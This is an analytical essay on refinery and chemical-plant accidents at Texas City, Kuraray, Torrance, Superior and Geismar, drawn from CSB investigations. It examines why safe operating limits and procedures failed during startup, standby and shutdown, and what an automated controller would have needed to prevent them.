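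By 1:04 p.m. product was leaving faster than feed was coming in, but the level kept rising. Until then, a cold layer at the top had condensed the vapour bubbles rising from the hot liquid below. Opening the outlet sent hot product through a heat exchanger that warmed the incoming feed, which carried more heat into the upper half of the tower. As the contents approached their boiling point, the bubbles stopped collapsing and the liquid swelled. The right response to a high level depended on how hot the tower already was. Opening the outlet would have been harmless at 10 a.m., but by 1 p.m. it helped push the liquid over the top.

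At 1:14, the liquid overflowed into a pipe that ran 148 feet down to the relief valves. The weight of a raffinate column that high adds about 40 psi, and the valves were set to open at 40, 41 and 42 psi. They stayed open for about six minutes and released an estimated 51,900 gallons into a 1950s blowdown drum with a stack open to the air. The drum and stack together could hold 22,800 gallons, and the drum's high-level alarm also failed.

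Some of the liquid drained to the sewer, and about 7,600 gallons shot out of the stack and fell to the ground. An idling diesel truck probably ignited the vapour cloud, which exploded at 1:20. The blast injured 180 people and killed 15 contract workers in and around nearby trailers, none of whom were involved in the startup.

### The earlier startups and BP's written limits

Control system records cover 19 startups of the tower between April 2000 and March 2005, the last of which ended in the explosion. In 15, the level rose above the transmitter's range, and in eight it stayed there for more than an hour. The pressure exceeded its 32 psi alarm point in 14. Level and pressure both stayed within bounds in only one startup. BP had not treated any of the first 18 as abnormal, and engineers and supervisors told CSB they did not know about the deviations.

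By then, exceeding the heating limit was routine. The procedure allowed the liquid returning from the furnace to warm by 50 °F an hour, up to 275 °F. On the day of the accident it warmed by 73 °F an hour and reached 307 °F. In most of the 19 startups the rate had exceeded 100 °F an hour. A monitor enforcing the heating limit would have raised an alarm during most of the recorded startups, many of which exceeded the limit by more than the fatal one did.

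BP's list of safe operating limits had only one entry for this tower, a maximum pressure of 70 psi, which was out of date because BP had lowered the allowable pressure to 40 psi in 2003. The list had no upper limit on liquid level for this tower or the unit's other two distillation towers. BP's computer program for tracking excursions beyond its operating envelope also had no upper level limit for the tower, and nobody had ever switched on its reports to managers.

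Teams carried out a HAZOP, a guide-word study of how a process could go wrong, in 1993 and revised it in 1998 and 2003, but none of them recognized that an overfilled tower could send liquid to the blowdown drum. A separate review of the relief system dismissed overfilling as not credible because the tower had a level transmitter and an alarm. But BP did not list either instrument as safety-critical, and CSB found no record of any work on the transmitter in the five years before the accident.

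BP put more weight on the crew's actions than CSB did. BP's final investigation report called staff's failure to follow procedures a critical factor, according to EHS Today's *BP* (2005). CSB agrees that the operators departed from the procedure, but says that this was established practice and that managers did not enforce the procedure, which was outdated.

The procedure would probably have worked if the crew had followed it, even with the bad transmitter. It put the outlet valve under automatic control with a target level of 50%. The reading never fell below 78% while the tower was filling, so the controller would have kept opening the valve. The startup might have failed, however, because the operators feared that a swing in level from 50% would cut the furnace flow. An interlock shut down the furnace at low flow, but nothing automatic guarded against a high level. The crews kept the level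 high to avoid a shutdown, and nobody had explained the danger of doing so to them. Over the 19 startups, the tower spent more than 50 hours above its high-level alarm point and about five below its low-level one.

### The Hull simulation

A computer model can show what a different sequence of actions would have done. Isimite and Rubini (2016), in *A Dynamic HAZOP Case Study Using the Texas City Refinery Explosion*, built one at the University of Hull to test an addition to the ordinary HAZOP. A HAZOP team uses its experience to judge the consequences of a deviation. In a dynamic HAZOP, the team also simulates the deviation to see how temperatures and levels change over time.

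Isimite and Rubini used Aspen HYSYS, a commercial process simulator, and replaced the tower with a plain tank of 583 cubic metres. The tank is a reasonable approximation because laboratory samples showed that no distillation had taken place that day and the tower was only filling up. They reduced the 35 hydrocarbons in the feed to four groups by number of carbon atoms. The simulated level reached 47.9 metres at 1:12 p.m., close to the 48 metres (158 feet) that CSB gives for 1:04.

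They then applied the guide words "more temperature". In this version the crew lit all four burners at 10 a.m., instead of lighting two first and the other two over an hour later, and again left the outlet closed. By noon the feed was 43% hotter than in the reconstruction, and 40% of it was entering as vapour. The feed vaporized completely at 12:30 instead of 1:10, but the liquid level rose less than it had on the day of the accident.

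The last result shows the danger of watching only one variable. The hotter startup looks safer judged by level alone, but the feed boiled 40 minutes earlier. The model does not extend to the relief valves and the blowdown drum, so it is unknown whether the hotter startup would have ended better or worse. Isimite and Rubini list these as the appropriate safeguards against overpressure, although the flammable liquid escaped from the blowdown drum. A single-tank model also cannot easily represent the cold layer at the top, which was a large part of CSB's account of the overflow. Isimite and Rubini did not simulate opening the outlet earlier, the most useful alternative for a controller.

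They suggest that such simulations could persuade managers to act on a HAZOP's recommendations, and advise running them before the team meets because HAZOPs are already long. That seems a fair use for this kind of model. It can estimate the timing of a danger the team has already thought of, but somebody still has to choose which deviation to simulate.

The limits that applied to the tower during the startup were these:

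| Limit in force | Exceeded? | Could the control system see it? | What the procedure required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level: no upper safe limit, startup target of 50% (6.5 feet) | Target exceeded from the night shift on | Only up to 9 feet | Outlet valve in automatic, set at 50% |
| Pressure: safe limit listed as 70 psi, alarm at 32 psi | Safe limit no, alarm yes (peak of 63 psi) | Yes | Vent the nitrogen before starting |
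| Heating: 50 °F an hour, up to 275 °F | Yes (73 °F an hour, 307 °F) | Yes | The same |
| Feed in minus product out: none | No limit to exceed | Flows on separate screens, outlet meter wrong | Send product to storage, with no calculation |

The missing rule is to stop the feed when the tower's total inflow minus its total outflow reaches the planned startup fill volume, whatever the level transmitter reads.

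### Kuraray: liquid ethylene in a reactor meant for vapour

A small amount of liquid was enough to overpressure Kuraray's reactor, which never came close to filling. The plant makes a copolymer of ethylene and vinyl alcohol. On May 19, 2018, operators were starting up Reactor 2 after a maintenance shutdown that had begun in April. CSB's *Ethylene Release and Fire at Kuraray America, Inc. EVAL Plant* (2022) attributes the incident to cooling that was turned on too early.

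Vapour from the top of the reactor passes through a heat exchanger cooled by chilled liquid. During production, the exchanger removes the heat of reaction. At this stage of a startup there is no reaction, so no cooling is needed. But Kuraray had just installed a new refrigeration system, and the commissioning work had left liquid at about 4 °F circulating through the exchanger since May 14. The startup procedure had no step for operators to check for this.

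On the afternoon of May 18, operators began adding ethylene gas to raise the pressure and check for leaks. At 11:25 p.m. the pressure passed 400 psi. At that pressure, ethylene condenses on a surface as cold as the exchanger, and liquid began running into the reactor. The temperature inside fell through the night. At about 7 a.m. a supervisor noticed that the temperature was 17 °F and realized that the reactor probably contained liquid ethylene. The supervisor had the chilled liquid valves closed and expected the reactor to warm up by itself, as it had before.

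At 7:08 a board operator added steam to the water in the reactor's jacket to speed up the warming, and the liquid ethylene started to boil. Pure ethylene cannot stay liquid above about 49 °F at any pressure, so warming the reactor to its operating temperature would turn all of it into vapour. The operators stopped adding ethylene at 8:46, when the pressure was 606 psi, but the pressure kept rising because the liquid already in the reactor was still vaporising.

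| Time | Pressure | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| 7:11 a.m. | 495 psi | Procedure's maximum while heating and adding ethylene |
| 8:44 a.m. | 595 psi | Target in the night's instructions |
| 8:51 a.m. | 620 psi | High-pressure alarm |
| 9:01 a.m. | 640 psi | High-high alarm and interlock setting |
| 10:05 a.m. | 703 psi | A second board operator takes over the reactor |
| 10:28 a.m. | 740 psi (design setting) | Relief system opens |

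The relief system released 2,347 pounds of ethylene in less than three minutes. Its outlet pipe pointed sideways, toward contractors working on unrelated jobs, and a welding machine on a pickup truck probably ignited the gas. The fire and the scramble to escape injured 23 workers. CSB names the direction of the pipe as the cause of the accident. The same startup would probably have harmed nobody if the outlet had been well designed and pointed upward.

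### Five pressure limits and none that held

Kuraray had many limits for this reactor, and the strictest governed the order of the startup steps. At that point in the startup, the procedure called for a pressure of 150 psi and a temperature of 86 °F, followed by a flush with methanol and vinyl acetate. Operators were to raise the pressure further only during or after the flush. If they had followed this order, the pressure would have stayed far below the 400 psi at which the ethylene condensed.

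For the later stage, the procedure set a maximum of 565 psi while adding ethylene, and 495 psi while adding ethylene and heating at the same time. According to the procedure, the lower maximum left room for the pressure to rise without passing 595 psi, which was Reactor 2's normal operating pressure. This is a good example of a limit that depends on what other operations are under way.

But the operators also had nightly instructions from management to bring the pressure to 595 psi during the leak check, and they followed those. CSB concludes that Kuraray could have prevented the accident by following its written procedure.

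The next limits were the alarms at 620 and 640 psi. The pressure stayed above the higher one for 87 minutes, and the operators made 14 adjustments to a valve that sent vapour to the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas. They often restricted the flow because an environmental permit limited how much the plant could send there. A larger emergency valve to the flare was behind a locked cover, and opening it required a supervisor's approval. No document gave a pressure at which to open it. In 2015 a process hazard analysis (PHA), the team study that includes HAZOPs, recommended making this valve open automatically at high pressure. Kuraray planned the change for the 2018 startup but postponed it until 2019.

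The alarms were also among 552 that the control system produced for two board operators in the three and a half hours before the release. Neither operator remembered that Reactor 2's relief system opened at a different pressure from those on the plant's other three reactors, which opened at 1,150 psi. The operator who took over at 10:05 believed Reactor 2's opened at about 1,100 psi and thought the pressure was well below that.

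At 640 psi an interlock should have closed the feeds and fully opened the chilled liquid valve, but it was off. Earlier in the startup, the operators could not drain a batch of methanol from the reactor because a manual valve was closed. While looking for the cause, one of them triggered the interlock by hand, switched it off and never switched it back on. The feeds were already closed, so the interlock could only have helped by cooling the reactor. That would have lowered the pressure, but presumably by condensing ethylene back into the reactor. The supervisor had seen the same low temperature once before, after an interlock had opened the chilled liquid valves. The interlock suits a running reactor that is producing too much heat. In this startup it would have given the operators more time but would not have removed the liquid.

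Kuraray's official safe operating limit was the least useful of all because the company had set it at the reactor's design conditions of 740 psi and 203 °F, and the relief system also opened at 740 psi. Reaching the pressure limit would therefore set off the release it was meant to prevent. CSB notes that companies typically keep the maximum operating pressure below 90% of the relief setting, since relief valves can open a few percent early. For Reactor 2, that would have been 666 psi, which the pressure exceeded well before the second operator took over.

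The limits were also hard to find, because they were in a spreadsheet with hundreds of entries and the operating procedures did not mention them. One entry correctly stated that high pressure would release ethylene and cause a fire or explosion, and the listed responses included opening the emergency valve. Kuraray later told CSB that the alarm settings had also served as undocumented safe operating limits, although neither the procedures nor the training materials described them that way.

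No limit covered low temperature. The reactor once had alarms at 25 and 20 °F, and both would have sounded during the night, but Kuraray had disabled them in a campaign to reduce the number of alarms. The 2015 PHA had treated low temperature as an operational problem, not a safety one. The temperature itself may not have been a safety problem, but it was a sign that the reactor contained liquid, which was dangerous. When liquid and vapour share a vessel, the pressure depends on the temperature and hardly at all on the amount of liquid, so the operators could not tell from a normal pressure at 17 °F how much more vapour the liquid could produce.

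| Limit in force | Exceeded? | Could the control system see it? | What the procedure required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 psi before the flush | Yes, on the evening of May 18 | Yes | Start the flush before or while raising the pressure |
| 495 psi while heating and adding ethylene | Yes, at 7:11 a.m. | Yes | The same, but the nightly instructions said 595 psi |
| Alarm and interlock at 640 psi | Yes, for 87 minutes | Yes, with the interlock off | No written response to the alarm |
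| Safe operating limit of 740 psi | Only as the relief system opened | Yes | No mention of the limit |
| Low temperature: none | Fell to 17 °F | Displayed, with the alarms disabled | Nothing |

This startup would have broken a rule against raising the pressure far enough to condense ethylene while chilled liquid is circulating through the exchanger.

### What the limits would have stopped

Suppose an AI controller had run these startups with only the companies' official safe operating limits as its specification. At Texas City the tower pressure peaked at 63 psi, below the listed limit of 70 psi, so the startup stayed within limits until the explosion. Correcting the limit to 40 psi would hardly have helped, because the pressure passed 40 psi only about six minutes before the explosion, when the liquid was already spilling over. At Kuraray the controller would not have broken any limit until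 the ethylene was escaping.

This supports the claim that safe operating limits protect poorly during startup, though for a slightly different reason than expected. The two figures were equipment ratings, not descriptions of steady running. Such ratings specify what a vessel can withstand but are of little help in working out how to bring it safely into service.

Both companies' procedures set limits for startup, and obeying them would probably have prevented both accidents. BP's was a level target that an ordinary control loop could have held. Kuraray's were more sophisticated, with one pressure limit for heating, another for filling, and a rule about the order of steps. But managers did not enforce these limits. At BP they left deviations uncorrected for years, and at Kuraray they ordered a deviation in writing.

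The two accidents therefore call for different remedies. At Texas City, operators needed a way to estimate a tower level that the transmitter could not measure, and they could have done this by comparing the feed entering the tower with the product leaving it. At Kuraray, the pressure reading was on the screen all morning, so better measurement would not have helped. The most direct remedy would have been a control system that blocked pressure increases until after the flush. A controller would also have needed a rule for which document took priority, because following the nightly instructions meant breaking the procedure.

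It would also have needed a ranking of the limits. BP's operators risked a high liquid level to protect the furnace from low flow, and Kuraray's operators let the reactor pressure climb to keep the flare within its permit. Kuraray's written procedure gave venting for safety priority over the emissions limit only after the accident.

The presence of people near the unit, which is not a process variable, mattered at both sites. BP's pre-startup review required a signature confirming that people with no part in the startup had left the area, but nobody carried out the review. Kuraray cleared the unit while it first let ethylene into the reactor, then allowed the contractors back for the rest of the startup. It now keeps a 50-foot exclusion zone around each reactor until the startup is over. An automated sequence could treat an empty zone as a permissive (a condition that must hold before the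 next step), provided that somebody checks the zone.

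## Refinery crackers in standby and shutdown: Torrance 2015 and Superior 2018

The accidents at Texas City and Kuraray happened as crews brought equipment into service. In February 2015, an explosion occurred at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, while a crew was holding a unit in standby. Another occurred at Husky Energy's refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, in April 2018, while a crew was shutting a unit down. Both units were fluid catalytic crackers, which turn heavy oil into gasoline and other light products. The United States has about 90 of them.

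### How a catalytic cracker keeps air and fuel apart

A cracker holds flammable vapour in one vessel and air in another, with open pipes between them. Oil enters the bottom of a tall pipe called the riser, where it meets hot powdered catalyst. The oil vaporizes and breaks into smaller molecules in about two seconds. The vapour separates from the catalyst in the reactor at the top of the riser, then flows to a distillation tower called the main column.

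By then the catalyst has a coating of coke. It falls through a standpipe into the regenerator, where a blower supplies air and the coke burns off at 1,300 °F or more. The clean catalyst then returns to the riser. In each direction, a slide valve controls the flow of catalyst by moving a plate across an opening. The plate needs a small clearance to move when hot, so even a new valve leaks gas when closed.

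In normal running, the gases stay apart because of pressure. Powder with gas blowing through it behaves like a liquid, so a tall column of it presses down on whatever is below. CSB's *FCC Unit Explosion and Asphalt Fire at Husky Superior Refinery* (2022) gives measurements from the Superior unit. The regenerator ran about 3 psi above the reactor, but the catalyst in the standpipe added about 9 psi above the spent catalyst valve, the one between the reactor and the regenerator. If P_R is the reactor pressure, P_G the regenerator pressure and h the pressure from the catalyst, the margin that keeps air from rising into the reactor is

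m = P_R + h − P_G = 9 − 3 = 6 psi.

Superior's control system sounded alarms when this margin fell to about 3 psi. It began closing the slide valves at 2 psi and shut them completely at zero.

When the catalyst stops circulating, it settles within minutes and h drops to almost nothing, even if the standpipe is still full. Settled catalyst is about 40% empty space, so gas can pass through it. If the vessel pressures stay the same, m becomes −3 psi, and the pressure difference that was harmless during normal running pushes air up into the reactor, toward the fuel.

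A shutdown therefore needs a different barrier, which is usually steam. Operators feed steam into the reactor until its pressure is above that of both the regenerator and the main column, so that any leak carries steam outward. UOP, which licensed the Superior unit's design, recommends keeping the reactor about 2 psi above the regenerator. The steam has to hold until workers can insert a blind, a solid metal plate, in the pipe between the reactor and the main column. With P_C for the main column pressure, the conditions are:

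| Mode | What keeps air and fuel apart | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running | Circulating catalyst and the pressure balance | P_R + h > P_G |
| Standby or shutdown | Steam in the reactor | P_R > P_G and P_R > P_C |
| Isolated for maintenance | Blind between reactor and main column | Blind in place |

### Torrance: hydrocarbons reach the air side

CSB's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017) traces the accident to a vibrating expander, a turbine that uses gas from the regenerator to help drive the air blower. On February 16, 2015, the vibration reached its limit and the control system put the unit into "Safe Park", ExxonMobil's name for standby. The slide valves closed, the oil feed and the blower stopped, and steam began flowing into the riser.

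Hydrocarbons kept circulating through the main column. The electrostatic precipitator, which removes catalyst dust from the regenerator's exhaust, stayed on to meet emissions rules. Its charged plates give off sparks.

ExxonMobil relied on two barriers in Safe Park: a layer of catalyst on top of the closed spent catalyst valve and steam pressure in the reactor. The catalyst layer failed within minutes, draining through a gap of about 16 square inches that six years of abrasive flow had worn in the valve.

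The company classed the valve as safety-critical and tested it by partly closing it while the unit was running. That test showed the valve could move, but not that it could hold catalyst. The valve had also gone longer than the four to five years ExxonMobil expected between overhauls. A company review had identified erosion as a threat to the valve but listed only a financial consequence, because it considered only normal operation.

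After four failed attempts to restart the expander, managers decided to have workers open it for inspection. Site rules normally required blinds on the connecting pipes, but blinding the inlet meant removing a section of pipe. ExxonMobil had faced the same problem in 2012 and had done the job without incident under a "Variance", a management-approved departure from its rules. The Variance let workers enter the expander without a blind at the inlet, provided that both slide valves were closed and at least 2,000 pounds of steam an hour flowed into the reactor.

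In 2015, one manager took the old Variance to five others individually for approval. They held no formal meeting about it, and nobody checked whether the unit was in the same condition as before. CSB compared the plant data from the two years:

| | 2012 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Spent catalyst valve | Closed | Closed |
| Minimum steam in the Variance | 2,000 pounds an hour | 2,000 pounds an hour |
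| Actual riser steam during the work | About 7,000 pounds an hour | About 7,500 pounds an hour |
| Pressure from catalyst above the valve | About 5 psi | About 0 |
| Main column pressure | About 4 psi | About 9 to 10 psi |

The main column pressure was higher in 2015 because a heat exchanger was leaking naphtha, a light hydrocarbon, into hot heavy oil, where it vaporized. ExxonMobil had planned to clean and inspect the exchanger in 2013 but postponed the work because a valve needed to isolate the exchanger would not close properly.

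On the morning of February 18, workers found steam blowing from a flange they had opened at the expander outlet. The steam was coming from the reactor through the worn valve, which meant the catalyst barrier was gone. A manager asked in notes written that morning whether the leaking valve invalidated the Variance, but the work continued.

Operators cut the riser steam from about 20,000 to 7,500 pounds an hour by 7:16 a.m. so that the workers could reach the flange safely. The reactor pressure fell below the main column pressure, and hydrocarbons flowed back into the reactor, through the worn valve and the regenerator, and toward the precipitator. A supervisor's personal gas alarm sounded at 8:07, and several more sounded at about 8:40. Operators evacuated the unit and raised the steam flow to 35,000 pounds an hour, but the hydrocarbons had already passed the regenerator. The precipitator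 exploded at 8:48.

Four contract workers sought first aid for injuries from running away. A large piece of debris landed within a few feet of tanks containing highly toxic hydrofluoric acid. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB issues final report on 2015 FCC unit blast at ExxonMobil refinery*, the refinery ran at limited capacity for more than a year, which cost California motorists an estimated $2.4 billion.

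### Meeting the limits without having the barriers

The Torrance crew met both of the Variance's operating conditions. The valve was closed, and the riser steam flow alone was almost four times the minimum. But a closed valve does not always hold catalyst, and steam flow does not guarantee a particular pressure. CSB calls valve position and steam flow indirect measures and suggests two direct ones, the catalyst level above the valve and the pressure difference between the reactor and the main column.

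An instrument already in place could have revealed the missing catalyst. It measured the pressure difference across the spent catalyst valve. In 2012, engineers compared this reading with the pressure difference between the vessels and found it was 5 psi higher, which showed that there was catalyst above the valve. In 2015 the two figures closely matched because there was none, but managers did not check.

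The second barrier was harder to check. Because of how the main column's pressure sensors were set up, nobody could tell from the plant data whether the reactor's pressure was above or below the column's. This was also true in 2012, so the earlier success is poor evidence that 7,000 pounds of steam an hour was enough. The catalyst may have been the only barrier that worked that time. No engineer had calculated the 2,000-pound minimum. One operator asked a supervisor, "Shouldn't it be a lot higher than that?" The supervisor replied that the engineers had looked at it.

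The gas detection also depended on the operating mode. A 2006 hazard study had recommended sensors that would shut off the precipitator if flammable vapour approached. ExxonMobil installed carbon monoxide analysers, reasoning that any hydrocarbons would partly burn in the hot regenerator and produce carbon monoxide. In Safe Park the regenerator was too cool to burn the hydrocarbons, so they passed through undetected.

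ExxonMobil had procedures for entering and leaving Safe Park, but none for staying in it. Operators therefore had no safe operating limits for standby and no stated condition that required a full shutdown.

### Superior: air reaches the hydrocarbon side

On April 26, 2018, the board operator at Superior switched off the precipitator at about 5:30 a.m., before stopping the oil feed, because managers had repeatedly stressed the danger after the Torrance explosion. CSB found that the workforce had learned from Torrance that fuel could flow into the air side, but did not understand that air could also flow into the fuel side.

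The refinery was shutting down for maintenance, which it did about every five years, and 800 to 900 people were on site. The board operator, who had never shut down this unit before, stopped the feed at about 5:40 and closed both slide valves by 5:48, but the control system showed the spent catalyst valve still 2% open. Other operators tightened it by hand, but by 6:16 the reactor's level instrument showed no catalyst. The spent catalyst valve was badly eroded here too. The refinery expected this wear and replaced the valve at each major shutdown, even though its automatic protection against reverse flow depended on the valve closing.

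The refinery's procedure required operators to keep the regenerator at a higher pressure than the reactor, the opposite of UOP's guidance, and to keep the main column 1 psi below the regenerator. The board operator found such a small difference hard to hold and kept a wider one to "err on the side of caution". The regenerator stayed 3 to 10 psi above the reactor for most of the morning. Because the procedure was backwards, the wider difference pushed more air into the reactor.

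The air flowed on with the steam to the main column, where only the steam condensed. A compressor that was still running sent the air to the gas concentration unit, a group of vessels that separate the lighter products.

The clearest warning came from four boilers in another part of the refinery, where excess oxygen in the exhaust rose from 3% to 6% sometime before 8:00. The boilers burned gas that came partly from the cracker, and CSB considers the shutdown the likely cause. A technician went to check the analysers, but the readings had returned to normal by 8:30, and nobody connected the rise with the cracker. From about 9:00, as operators lowered the pressure in the gas concentration unit, the valve that let gas out to the boilers stayed closed, so the air still arriving could no longer leave that way.

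At 9:58 two of the vessels exploded. Their pressure was about 166 psi, well below their design pressure of 250 psi, and the instruments in that section had shown no sudden change. The likely ignition source was iron sulfide, a deposit that can heat up and ignite on contact with oxygen.

The gases in the vessels could ignite once oxygen exceeded about 11% of the volume. CSB calculated that this could happen if only 0.2% of the air entering the regenerator over the four hours reached the gas concentration unit. A valve that stops 99% of the flow could therefore still let through enough air for the gases to ignite, if the air has time to collect.

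The explosion injured 36 workers and caused about $550 million in damage, but nobody died. Many contractors were on a scheduled break and had moved into blast-resistant buildings or away from the unit. Debris punctured an asphalt tank about 200 feet away, spilling about 17,000 barrels of hot asphalt, which caught fire two hours later. The city evacuated 2,507 residents, partly because the refinery stored hydrofluoric acid. The acid tank was closer to the explosion than the asphalt tank was.

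### The safeguards for a shutdown

The CSB lists seven common "transient operation safeguards" for preventing an explosion while a cracker is starting up, shutting down or in standby. The last column of the table below compares them with what happened at Superior.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Superior on April 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Steam barrier in the reactor | Keeps air and hydrocarbons on opposite sides | Absent, with the regenerator at the higher pressure |
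| Gas purge of the main column | Sweeps air out to the flare | Absent |
| Closed slide valves | Slow the flow of gas | Closed, one badly worn |
| Catalyst left above the valves | Slows the flow of gas | Lost from above the worn valve |
| Compressor shutdown | Keeps air out of the gas concentration unit | One of three still running |
| Precipitator shutdown | Removes an ignition source | Done |
| Valves on hydrocarbon feeds | Stop oil from entering the reactor | Feed stopped |

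The refinery had UOP's guidance on file in a 2016 manual and in an older one that may date from the unit's design in 1960. The instruction to keep the reactor at the higher pressure was in the 2016 manual's shutdown chapter, but the explanation was in the startup chapter. The refinery recertified its procedures every year, but no process engineer or outside expert had reviewed the cracker's procedures for at least 25 years.

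A correct procedure would have been hard to follow with the instruments available. The gauge for the pressure difference between the regenerator and the reactor could not show values below zero, and the reactor had no pressure gauge of its own, so operators could not have confirmed that the reactor was 2 psi above the regenerator. CSB attributes these limitations to UOP's original design.

Environmental rules also influenced the shutdown, because the refinery usually ran its compressors for as long as possible to reduce flaring. Most crackers have centrifugal compressors, which operators typically shut down early because they become unstable at low flow. Superior's piston compressors could keep running. Most refineries therefore have a mechanical reason to shut their compressors down early, whether or not their operators know that this also keeps air out of the gas concentration unit.

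After the accident, the American Fuel and Petrochemical Manufacturers (AFPM), a trade association, surveyed other refineries. Most respondents expected slide valves to close on demand but not to be gas-tight, and they controlled leakage with pressure and an inert barrier such as steam. Superior was unusual in lacking a steam barrier. Some refineries required oxygen measurement in the main column's overhead system, but many, like Superior, did not measure it at all. Many sites aimed to keep oxygen there below 2%, whether by measurement or calculation.

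CSB's 2017 Torrance report describes the catalyst as a "plug" that prevents gases from passing between the vessels, although an appendix notes that even new slide valves may leak. Its 2022 Superior report calls the similar term "catalyst seal" misleading and says hazard studies should not count slide valves or catalyst levels as an independent layer of protection. Anyone who sets limits from the Torrance report alone could overestimate the protection the catalyst provides.

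### One forbidden event, two directions

At both refineries, the hazard was air mixing with hydrocarbons. Hydrocarbons flowed to the air side at Torrance when the main column pressure rose above the reactor pressure. At Superior, the regenerator pressure was above the reactor pressure, so air flowed to the hydrocarbon side. To guard against both, the reactor must be at a higher pressure than the main column and the regenerator whenever the feed is off and the blind is not yet in place.

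At Superior, applying a pressure limit from normal running during the shutdown would have been dangerous. The regenerator normally ran 3 psi above the reactor, so a controller told to preserve that difference would have driven air into the reactor. The unit's automatic protection would not have helped either, because it responded to a low pressure margin only by closing slide valves that were already closed. In 2016, a study team at the refinery analysed 126 accident scenarios for the cracker. Thirty-nine involved reverse flow, but none of those covered startup or shutdown.

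The two accidents also show that stopping a unit or holding it in standby is hazardous. ExxonMobil's managers kept the Torrance unit in Safe Park partly because it could restart faster from there, and partly because they believed a full shutdown would expose workers to greater hazards. CSB argues that the loss of the catalyst barrier should have triggered a full shutdown. That seems right, because steam was then the only barrier left and nobody knew how much was needed. But the managers' concern was reasonable in principle, because a full shutdown also depends on the steam barrier for hours. Superior's crew was still about two hours from inserting the blind when the vessels exploded.

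Emergency actions also carry risks. At a 2022 AFPM conference, a speaker described one refinery's calculation of what would happen if the spent catalyst valve failed to close on demand. In 90 to 240 seconds, the catalyst could drain from the standpipe and the pressure across the valve could equalize. In some cases operators could use steam to raise the reactor pressure 1 or 2 psi above the regenerator pressure. In worse cases the speaker recommended shutting down the air blower, but that can let hydrocarbons collect in the regenerator or leave too little steam flowing to the main column. A fallback action for an AI controller would need the same kind of analysis before anyone called it safe.

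The 2018 Superior accident happened during a planned shutdown and cost eleven times the $50 million threshold that Jarvis and Goddard used for large losses. They found no losses that large during planned shutdowns, but their data end in 2015.

### Recommendations and industry guidance

After the Torrance accident, the CSB asked ExxonMobil to write procedures for every operating mode of its US crackers, including standby. It also recommended that a team including an experienced operator review any variance before managers approve it. It asked both ExxonMobil and the refinery's new owner, Torrance Refining Company, to define what each safety-critical device must do in each mode and how to test that the device can do it.

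CSB also asked the new owner to prevent ignition in the precipitator and to analyse the risk from its location. According to CSB's *Status Change Summary*, the company finished the location analysis in 2018 and by 2021 had installed restraints to catch debris from an explosion. The restraints protect the surrounding equipment but do not keep hydrocarbons out of the precipitator.

AFPM presented the lessons of Torrance at a conference in 2017, but they didn't reach Superior's staff well enough to prevent the 2018 accident. After Superior, it ran the survey and a webinar on crackers in transient operation. In 2021 and 2022 it added more webinars and guidance on purging and measuring oxygen. But when CSB published its Superior report in December 2022, no industry publication set basic safety expectations for all crackers. More than six companies license the technology, each with its own designs.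 CSB asked the American Petroleum Institute, which writes industry standards, to produce one covering startup, shutdown and standby. It also asked OSHA for guidance on analysing the hazards of operating procedures, and the Environmental Protection Agency to inspect crackers at refineries that use hydrofluoric acid.

For Superior, CSB recommended the steam barrier, the gas purge, a check on oxygen, and written limits for transient operation with a planned response to each deviation. The refinery, which Cenovus Energy now owns, was already planning some of this as part of a rebuild that had cost $1.2 billion by 2022. The plans included an oxygen analyser, a separate reactor pressure gauge, and a pressure-difference gauge that reads from about −5 to +7 psi. They also included an automatic safety system that can bring the reactor pressure above the regenerator pressure, so the steam barrier no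 longer depends entirely on an operator following procedure.

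## Wrong valve combinations: Geismar 2013, Martinez 2023 and Monaca 2025

At Torrance and Superior, gas flowed the wrong way past valves that operators had closed. The next three accidents came from the valve line-up, meaning which valves were open and which were closed. In Geismar, Louisiana, hot water ran into a heat exchanger whose other side was shut off. In Martinez, California, an open valve let liquid flow around a heater instead of through it. In Monaca, Pennsylvania, two open valves connected a furnace with lit pilots to a tower full of flammable gas.

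### Geismar: heat into a closed vessel

Williams' olefins plant in Geismar makes ethylene and propylene. One of its distillation columns separates propylene from propane and is heated by reboilers, heat exchangers in which hot water flows through tubes and boils the propane in the shell around them. In the original 1967 design, two reboilers ran all the time with no valves between them and the column, so the relief valve on top of the column protected them too. But the water left tarry deposits, and cleaning the reboilers meant stopping the column. CSB's *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016) describes how Williams added valves in 2001 so that one reboiler could run while the other was being cleaned or kept as a spare. Closing these valves could also cut the spare off from the relief valve on the column, which was the only one protecting it.

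In February 2012, after maintenance on Reboiler B, workers filled its shell with nitrogen at about 50 psi and left it on standby behind one closed valve at the inlet and one at the outlet. Over the next 16 months, liquid propane got in until the shell was at least 65% full. The CSB could not determine whether a valve had leaked or someone had opened one by mistake. Valves of this size can leak a little and still pass the industry's test, as these did after the accident. The shell had no pressure gauge. A gauge would have read at least 124 psi, a sign that something other than the nitrogen was inside.

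On the morning of June 13, 2013, staff noticed that the hot water flow through the working reboiler had been dropping for a day. An operations supervisor went out to find the cause, told colleagues they might have to switch reboilers, and tried to see the operations manager, who was not available. At 8:33 a.m. the supervisor probably opened the hot water valves on Reboiler B. The table shows the line-up investigators found afterwards.

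| Valve on Reboiler B | Position | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hot water inlet | Partly open | Water at about 185 °F enters the tubes |
| Hot water outlet | Fully open | Water keeps flowing |
| Propane inlet | Closed | Propane cannot return to the column |
| Propane outlet | Closed | No path to the relief valve |

The liquid propane expanded as it warmed until it filled the shell. The pressure then climbed steeply because liquid barely compresses. The shell had a maximum working pressure of 300 psi and a test pressure of 450 psi. It burst at between 674 and 1,212 psi, about three minutes after the water began to flow. The propane flashed into vapour and ignited.

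One operator died at the scene and the supervisor died the next day. Another 167 people reported injuries. Of these, 164 were contractors, many of them at the plant for an expansion project. The plant was down for 18 months. *Propylene Fractionator Reboiler Shell Rupture* (Marsh, 2023) puts the cost at $510 million. It states that the supervisor was bringing the spare reboiler into service, but the CSB could not establish why the supervisor opened the valves.

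If the shell had held only nitrogen, this line-up would probably have been harmless. Heating sealed nitrogen from 80 to 185 °F raises its pressure from 50 psi to only about 63 psi. The supervisor had no instrument to show whether the shell was full of nitrogen or propane.

A safe order was to open the propane valves before the hot water valves, but Williams had no procedure for switching these reboilers. It relied on a generic one, last revised in 1996, for reboilers with the process fluid inside the tubes and the heating fluid outside. In this reboiler the process fluid was in the shell, outside the tubes, so a worker who followed the procedure could have heated a closed shell.

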